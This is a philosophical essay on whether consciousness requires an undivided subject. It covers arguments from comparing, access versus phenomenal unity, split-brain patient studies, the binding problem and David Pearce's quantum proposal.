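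A defender of the argument may point out that each column still receives a digit from each number. By the fourth step, we should then ask the same question about the column. But in some systems, each part has only one thing. Many staircases have a switch at the top and another at the bottom for the same lamp. An electrician can wire them so that the lamp is on when one switch is up and the other is down, and off otherwise. Neither switch affects the other, yet the lamp shows whether their positions differ. If discriminating is responding differently to two things because they differ, then parts that have one each can discriminate together, and the third premise is false.

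The defender will probably reply that neither device really compares anything. The circuit would also have output 2 for 9 and 7, so its output doesn't show which numbers differed. The 5 and the 3 are lost in the result, as the separate forces are lost in the ball's motion. Lotze requires the two things compared to be held together and yet kept distinct, and on the defender's view the circuit doesn't do this.

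An engineer could fix that by storing the 5 and the 3 so that the circuit can use them along with the answer. The circuit could then report that 5 is larger than 3 by 2, or find another pair with the same difference. Otto and Matilda, who each see only one wall, can't pick out another pair of blues that differ by exactly as much as theirs. The improved circuit keeps the numbers distinct and uses them together, even though it has parts.

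To exclude the improved circuit, the defender has to add that comparing is *conscious*, so that the 5, the 3 and their difference must all appear to something at once. The third premise is then much more plausible, because two people who each see one colour don't have an experience of both. But the argument is now about experience, and no longer shows that discriminating requires an undivided subject. A reductionist will say that conscious comparing is a much richer version of what the circuit does. A defender who disagrees needs another argument, such as the one about zombies, to show that experience is more than that. Even then, it wouldn't follow that the subject has no parts, because a property dualist can say that the thing with the further property is a brain.

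### A single subject without a soul

The philosopher Galen Strawson is a materialist, but he believes Kant's opponents were nearly right. In *Fundamental Singleness*, Strawson (2010) offers a version of the argument that he considers sound. He begins by claiming that experience is real and that there can't be an experience without something that has it, because a pain that hurts nobody wouldn't be a pain.

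Strawson then considers the subject only in what he calls the living moment of experience, the shortest time in which experience can be going on. He thinks this is much shorter than a third of a second. Whatever the subject experiences in that moment, such as a colour, a sound and an ache, it experiences from a single perspective. Strawson admits that this is trivially true, but he thinks it shows that something exists, at least for that moment, with a unity as strong as any unity could be. He argues that we may call this unity a subject, although we may also call it a thought or an experience.

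Strawson takes the subject to be something physical, so he doesn't need a soul for this. He thinks nothing has a better claim to be called a single physical object. He also doesn't need to say that each person contains only one subject at a time. If a human being could have two separate fields of experience at once, each would be single in its own way. Kant remarked that people care about the soul's simplicity only because they want to distinguish it from matter, which can always fall apart. Strawson's subject doesn't help them do that, because it is itself physical.

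The step from the perspective to the object is open to Kant's objection. Everything in an experience belongs to one perspective, but the physical thing that has the experience could still have many parts, as a brain does even in a tenth of a second, unless for some further reason only an undivided thing could have a single perspective. Without that reason, Strawson's argument supports Aristotle's claim that the subject is one, but not Clarke's claim that it is indivisible.

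Strawson also suggests that the subject and its experience may not be distinct, which is close to James's idea that the passing thought does the comparing. He regards how long such subjects last as a question for science. If they last only a fraction of a second, none lasts long enough to compare two plates in the way Lotze described. The cook needs a second or two to look from one plate to the other. Several subjects would come and go in that time, and the last would have to rely on a memory of what an earlier one saw.

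## Whether a system of parts can have one unified experience

People compare only a few of the things they experience at any moment. Suppose the cook goes to a concert on her night off and sips a beer during a song. She doesn't compare the taste with the music, yet she seems to experience both together, not just each separately. If she listened while the man beside her drank, nobody would have an experience that combined her music with his beer. Schwitzgebel (2024) introduces the unity of consciousness with a similar example in *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, though he goes on to doubt that ordinary experience has much unity.

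The argument from comparing didn't show that the subject has no parts. But the unity of a whole field of experience could still be a problem for reductionists if integrated abilities don't provide it.

### Using things together and experiencing them together

In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) distinguish several meanings of "unity". A person can experience the colour and shape of a glass as belonging to one object, and can see the glass and a stage in one space. Neither kind of unity covers all experiences, because a gloomy mood need not seem to belong to any object or place. A person's experiences are also unified in that they all belong to that person, but this is true by definition.

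The remaining two kinds of unity matter most here. Two states are *access-unified* if their contents are available together for report, reasoning and deliberate action. The cook can say that the beer is warm and the band is out of tune, and she can leave for both reasons. Two states are *phenomenally unified* if there is something it is like to be in both at once, and this joint experience includes each state. Bayne and Chalmers say that the larger experience *subsumes* the smaller ones. As a rough test, A subsumes B if having A and B together feels no different from having A alone. Tasting beer while hearing music subsumes tasting beer, because adding the taste to an experience that already includes it changes nothing.

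Bayne and Chalmers's unity thesis is that all the experiences a subject has at one time must be phenomenally unified, so that a single total experience includes them all. This is a stronger claim than that one subject has them all, because many mental states don't combine in this way. A cook who has written 300 recipes may believe of each one that it has no mistakes, without believing that all 300 are correct. If she is 99% sure of each, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that every recipe is correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Bayne and Chalmers think experiences differ from beliefs in this way, partly because it is so hard to imagine someone having two experiences at once without there being something it is like to have both together. They don't regard this as proof, since something may be possible even if nobody can imagine it.

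### From unity to something more

An opponent of reductionism can use the distinction like this:

1. The cook's taste of beer and her hearing of music are phenomenally unified.
2. Abilities, however well integrated, provide only access unity.
3. Phenomenal unity is something over and above access unity.
4. So her experience is something over and above her integrated abilities.

The third premise needs the most support. Bayne and Chalmers cite Sperling's experiment with grids of letters as a case where access unity fails but phenomenal unity seems to survive. On their reading, people could access each row but not all the rows together, as expected when information passes through a channel with limited capacity. Yet there was presumably something it was like to see the whole grid, whether the letters looked like sharp shapes or hazy patches.

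A reductionist can answer that people had joint access to something, since they could say that letters filled the grid. If they experienced only this gist, they had joint access to everything they experienced together. If they experienced the shape of every letter, as Block believes, the reductionist needs a looser notion of access, on which two contents belong together when each is available to the same system, even if the system can't use both.

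Without cases like Sperling's, the third premise depends on our ability to conceive of a creature with joint access but no joint experience. This is the zombie argument applied to unity, and it is unlikely to persuade anyone unconvinced by the original.

Bayne and Chalmers use the unity thesis to challenge particular theories, including Rosenthal's view that a state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in it. The cook might think "I am tasting beer" and "I am hearing music" without thinking "I am tasting beer and hearing music". On Rosenthal's view both states would then be conscious, but there might be nothing it is like to have both together. So either the theory or the unity thesis is false. A defender of the theory can reply that unity is common but not necessary, though Bayne and Chalmers see no reason why people would usually have such complicated thoughts.

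Duindam (2019) thinks the unity thesis is too weak to refute any major theory, because every plausible definition of "subject" makes it trivially true. For example, if a subject is defined as whatever has a single total experience, then two experiences that aren't unified belong to two subjects, and the thesis holds no matter what happens in anyone's brain.

### Unity without a meeting place

Reductionists can deny that the taste and the music have to come together anywhere. Dennett calls the imagined place where they would meet the Cartesian theatre. In *Consciousness Explained* he compares the brain with the British Empire at the end of the War of 1812. Diplomats signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814, but British and American troops fought at New Orleans two weeks later because the news hadn't reached them. Officials in London knew before the generals in America did, and there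 was no precise moment when the Empire as a whole found out. A brain can represent a taste and a chord as simultaneous without processing them at the same time or in the same place, just as a diary can record that two things happened at once even though the writer described them one after the other.

This may suggest that the cook's experiences are unified *because* her brain represents them as being together. Susan Hurley objected to that idea in *Consciousness in Action* (1998). Suppose the cook's brain does represent this taste and this music as belonging together. That representation is one more item in her mind. If it isn't unified with the taste and the music, it joins them no better than another person's thought would. If it is unified with them, something has to explain that unity, and a further representation would raise the same question.

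Hurley's objection works against theories on which unity is part of what an experience represents, but not against the view that unity consists in what the representations *do*. On that view, the taste and the music are unified because the same processes of memory, planning and report can draw on both, and this can be true without anything in the brain representing it. Phenomenal unity would then be joint availability described from the subject's point of view. The cook finds her experiences together whenever she introspects because introspection is one of the processes that draw on all of them.

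On this view, unity can be partial. Hurley imagined someone who experiences red, heat and dizziness, with red unified with each of the others but heat not unified with dizziness. She thought we could not distinguish this person from two people, one who experiences red and heat and another who experiences red and dizziness, by what their experiences are like. She concluded that we need objective facts as well as facts about what experience is like to say whether someone's experience is unified. Bayne and Chalmers reply that each of the two people has a total experience, whereas the one person has none. They suspect that such a person is impossible. But a brain could easily make red and heat available to one process, red and dizziness to another, and heat and dizziness together to none. So a reductionist who identifies unity with joint availability has to accept that Hurley's case is possible.

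### Is everyday experience unified?

Dennett has also argued that consciousness is much less unified than it seems. Schwitzgebel suggests something similar about a driver who is thinking about philosophy on a familiar road. Seeing the road, feeling the wheel and thinking about philosophy affect one another only a little. Seeing the road leads to small movements of the hands, but only an emergency interrupts the thinking. Schwitzgebel asks why we should believe that the driver has a single experience of all three.

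Checking whether one's experiences are unified may be what unifies them, so the fact that they seem obviously unified when one checks doesn't show that they always are. A four-year-old may similarly believe that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time she opens the door. Memory doesn't settle the matter either, since a single memory may combine experiences that were separate, just as three balls now in someone's hand may have been apart a moment ago. Schwitzgebel recommends setting a random beeper and asking at each beep whether the experiences just before it were unified. He tried this several times in a week and found the question hard to answer. One of his readers suggested instead that experience is always unified and introspection breaks it up.

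If Schwitzgebel is right, the unity thesis is false, or at least we have much less evidence for it than most philosophers suppose. He thinks unity probably comes in degrees. But one moment of unified experience is enough for the argument against reductionism, and he allows that people may have such moments when they reflect. He suggests that a higher-order representation of "this together with that" might do the unifying. Hurley would ask what unifies that representation with the rest. So even if unity is rare, the reductionist still has to explain it in terms of what the brain's representations do.

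### Cutting the corpus callosum

The *corpus callosum*, a bundle of more than 200 million nerve fibres, connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to relieve severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. An experimenter can therefore show something to one hemisphere and ask the other about it.

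Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients in the 1960s. The neuroscientist Michael Miller describes a typical result in Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025). With his eyes closed, a patient can name a comb in his right hand. If the comb is in his left hand, he can't say what it is, but when someone tells him to use it, he combs his hair.

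*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't say why. In another test, experimenters flashed a digit on his left. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether to guess higher or lower, until he said the right number. It looked as if two people were playing a guessing game, but Joe might instead have known the answer and had trouble saying it. Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients mostly behave like anyone else and say they feel the same as before the operation.

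Philosophers have described split-brain patients as two subjects, as one subject with two separate streams of experience, and as one subject whose experience is only partly unified. Bayne and Chalmers point out that the tests directly show only a failure of access. Suppose a patient sees "CAT" on the left and "DOG" on the right, writes "CAT" with her left hand and says "dog". She may have a single experience that includes both words but be unable to use them together. If so, she is badly wrong about her own experience, since she believes she sees only one word. The unity thesis would also hold if the patient were two subjects, each with a unified experience. Bayne later proposed that experience switches between the hemispheres as attention moves, according to Closer to Truth's *Bayne's Unified Multidimensional Consciousness*.

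### Patients who answer with either hand

*Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) reports on two patients with a completely cut corpus callosum. As textbooks predict, they couldn't compare things on opposite sides of the visual field. But contrary to the textbooks, they could tell when something appeared anywhere in the field and recognise its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. How they answered made no difference even when they were confident, and Pinto and colleagues took confidence as a sign of conscious perception. According to Neuroskeptic's *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, both patients also said that they saw the whole visual field and controlled their whole body. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception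 but doesn't create two perceivers.

*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) offers three other explanations. Simple information about where something is may cross between the hemispheres through deeper parts of the brain that the surgeon left intact. Either hemisphere can control either hand for simple movements such as pointing. The hemispheres may also give each other cues, perhaps through tiny movements of the eyes or face. An earlier patient, L.B., could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer to name larger ones. He admitted he counted silently until a number "stood out".

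Response times could reveal such tricks. Pinto and colleagues found no significant difference in response times between the two hands when patients showed where something was, but they didn't report times for spoken answers. The two groups also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say the patient could report where something was, but not what it was, when the "wrong" hemisphere had to answer.

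Volz and colleagues think that the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient has its own stream of consciousness. It can match pictures to words and remember what it has seen without the speaking hemisphere knowing. In a 1994 experiment, split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two halves of the visual field, but other people were no faster. This shows that the hemispheres can search independently, but it may not show that each has experiences. De Haan and colleagues mention studies in which each hemisphere of an undivided brain independently tracks moving objects on its own side, although the person seems to see them all.

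Both sides spoke at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* in March 2026. Miller reported that some patients who had recently had the surgery did Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and showed no sign of unified control. De Haan still doubted that there are two agents, but said only that cutting the connections does not *necessarily* create them. Pinto's patients had lived with a divided brain for decades, so they may have had time to learn unified control.

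### A centimetre of fibres

The new patients include a man known as B.T., whose surgeon had to stop early and left about one centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum. Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured how closely activity in his two hemispheres rose and fell together while he rested, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025). They compared six patients with 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (2025). Activity in the two hemispheres was largely not synchronised in the four patients with a complete cut, but the pattern was nearly normal in B.T. and another patient with a partial cut.

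Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, gave B.T. and three of the others simple bedside tests. These are the scores on tests in which information had to cross between the hemispheres:

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Counting fingers seen on the left | Showing on one hand where the other was touched | Naming objects in the left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
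| B.T. | About 1 cm left | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| N.R. | Fully cut | 2 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| T.J. | Fully cut | 0 of 3 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| L.J. | Fully cut | No score | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

T.J. provides the clearest evidence. When she had to point with the same hand that the experimenter had touched, she was right 26 times out of 26, so she could feel the touches. With the other hand she was right on 4 of 30 trials, fewer than expected from guessing among four fingers. But she said she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand.

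Some of the other numbers are too small to support much. Bekir and colleagues count B.T.'s score of four objects out of five as above chance and N.R.'s score of three as no better than chance, although the scores differ by only one object. They set chance at 20% because there were five objects, but someone who didn't know which objects to expect would rarely guess any of them. N.R. may therefore have had some communication between his hemispheres.

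All four patients still had the deeper connections between the hemispheres, so those connections alone weren't enough for normal performance. Time since surgery may also matter. Bekir and colleagues tested B.T. about six years after his operation and the others within three years of theirs, and they think his brain may have reorganised around the remaining fibres.

### What the theories predict

The main theories make different predictions about these patients:

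| View | After a complete cut | With a centimetre left |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Two subjects. | One subject, if the whole has a higher Φ than either half. |
| Workspace theory | Probably two, since each hemisphere can broadcast on its own. | Probably one, if broadcasts still reach both sides. |
| Unity as joint availability | Unity for whatever the patient can still use together. | Normal unity, if no abilities are missing. |
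| Unity thesis | One subject or two, but each with a unified experience. | The same. |

De Haan and colleagues also discuss the *recurrent processing* theory, which holds that experience depends on signals returning to earlier brain areas, not on report or access. Its supporters can argue that a split-brain patient has one mind and has lost only the ability to report everything in it.

At the 2026 symposium, the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that B.T.'s case fits integrated information theory. It also fits almost any other theory on which unity depends on communication between the hemispheres. A more distinctive prediction of integrated information theory is that one mind should suddenly become two when the surgeon cuts a few particular fibres. Someone who identifies unity with joint availability would expect unity to decline gradually, or at least in several steps. We probably can't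 tell from behaviour which prediction is right, because losing a few fibres out of millions would hardly change what the patient could do.

De Haan and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on speech or hand movements. A patient freely chooses one of four options and indicates the choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. In 20 trials, two independent choosers would agree about five times. If the hemispheres agreed all 20 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but they could still be communicating. If they agreed only about five times, this would be good evidence that each makes its own decisions. Bayne and Chalmers could still say that both choices belong to one experience that the patient can't access as a whole. So far, the experiments have measured what patients can do with information, and views that separate unity of experience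 from unity of access are compatible with any such result.

Split-brain patients count against the view, held by some defenders of the argument from comparing, that an indivisible soul does all the comparing. If it did, it is hard to see why it would need the corpus callosum to compare what is on the left with what is on the right. A dualist can answer that the soul receives its information through the brain, and that the operation interrupts this. But then the brain has to bring the information together before the soul can compare it.

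### Two binding problems

A similar question comes up within a single hemisphere. When someone sees a red square and a blue circle, partly different groups of cells respond to the colours and the shapes. Signals that indicated only "red, blue, square, circle" would fit a blue square and a red circle equally well. The *binding problem* is the question of how the brain matches each colour with the right shape.

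The brain sometimes combines the features of different objects by mistake. In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported that people who glimpse coloured letters while attending to something else may be sure that they saw a green X, when the X was red and another letter was green. R.M., a patient with damage to both parietal lobes (areas towards the back of the brain that help to locate things), made such mistakes even when he could look at two letters for several seconds. Treisman proposed that paying attention to a place joins the features found there. Other researchers have suggested that the brain joins features through cells that fire in step when they respond to the same object, or through cells that respond only to particular combinations.

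This problem is how the brain brings colour and shape together so that a person can report a red square or reach for it. Bayne and Chalmers distinguish it from the problem of why the person *experiences* a red square. They think a scientist could solve the first and still not know why there is any experience of the result. The second is the hard problem applied to one feature of experience. A reductionist will say that experiencing the red square as one thing consists in being able to pick it out, remember it and describe it as one thing. People who pair the features wrongly say that they *saw* a green X, which fits that view but also fits the view that a law of nature connects the two kinds of binding.

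Even a complete explanation of how features are combined into one object would not explain the cook's experience. She seems to experience her beer and her music together, although they are not features of one object and she doesn't confuse them.

### Pearce's quantum proposal

The philosopher David Pearce believes that no amount of signalling between separate cells could bind an experience. He thinks experience is the inner nature of physical things, much as Russellian monists do, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

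1. People have unified experiences.
2. In a classical system, separate parts exchange signals, and any experience there is belongs to the parts one by one.
3. So no classical system has a unified experience.
4. So a human brain is not just a classical system.

"Classical" here means that each part has its own definite state, as in physics before quantum mechanics. Pearce thinks a brain that worked only in this way would be many separate, tiny experiences, with no single subject who could taste beer while hearing music. He thinks digital computers are not unified subjects either, however intelligently they behave, because they process information by passing it between separate parts.

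Quantum mechanics allows several particles to share a single state that no list of their separate states can describe. Pearce conjectures that the cells responding to colour, shape and movement briefly share such a state, and that this state is the unified experience. The main difficulty is how short-lived these states would be. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's surroundings would destroy them within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, at least ten billion times longer. Many people take this to rule out quantum theories of the mind. Pearce accepts that the states are that brief and supposes that an experience is a rapid succession of them.

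Functionalists reject the second premise. They say that a unified experience is a state of the whole system, in which many contents are available to one another and to the same processes of thought and action. The premise resembles James's claim that a hundred feelings don't add up to a larger one, but functionalists don't try to combine tiny feelings in separate cells. If they are right, a brain or a computer could have a unified experience without any shared quantum state. Pearce will answer that availability is only more signalling. That is true, but it is an objection only if one already believes that experience is more than what a system does.

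Sharing a quantum state also doesn't by itself explain why a person's taste and hearing should be unified, since physicists find shared states in many things that nobody regards as subjects, such as the electrons in a superconductor. Pearce suggests looking for signs of quantum interference in networks of living nerve cells, and says that failing to find them would refute his conjecture. Finding them would show that nerve cells can share quantum states, but physicists would still need a reason to think that this sharing unifies experience.
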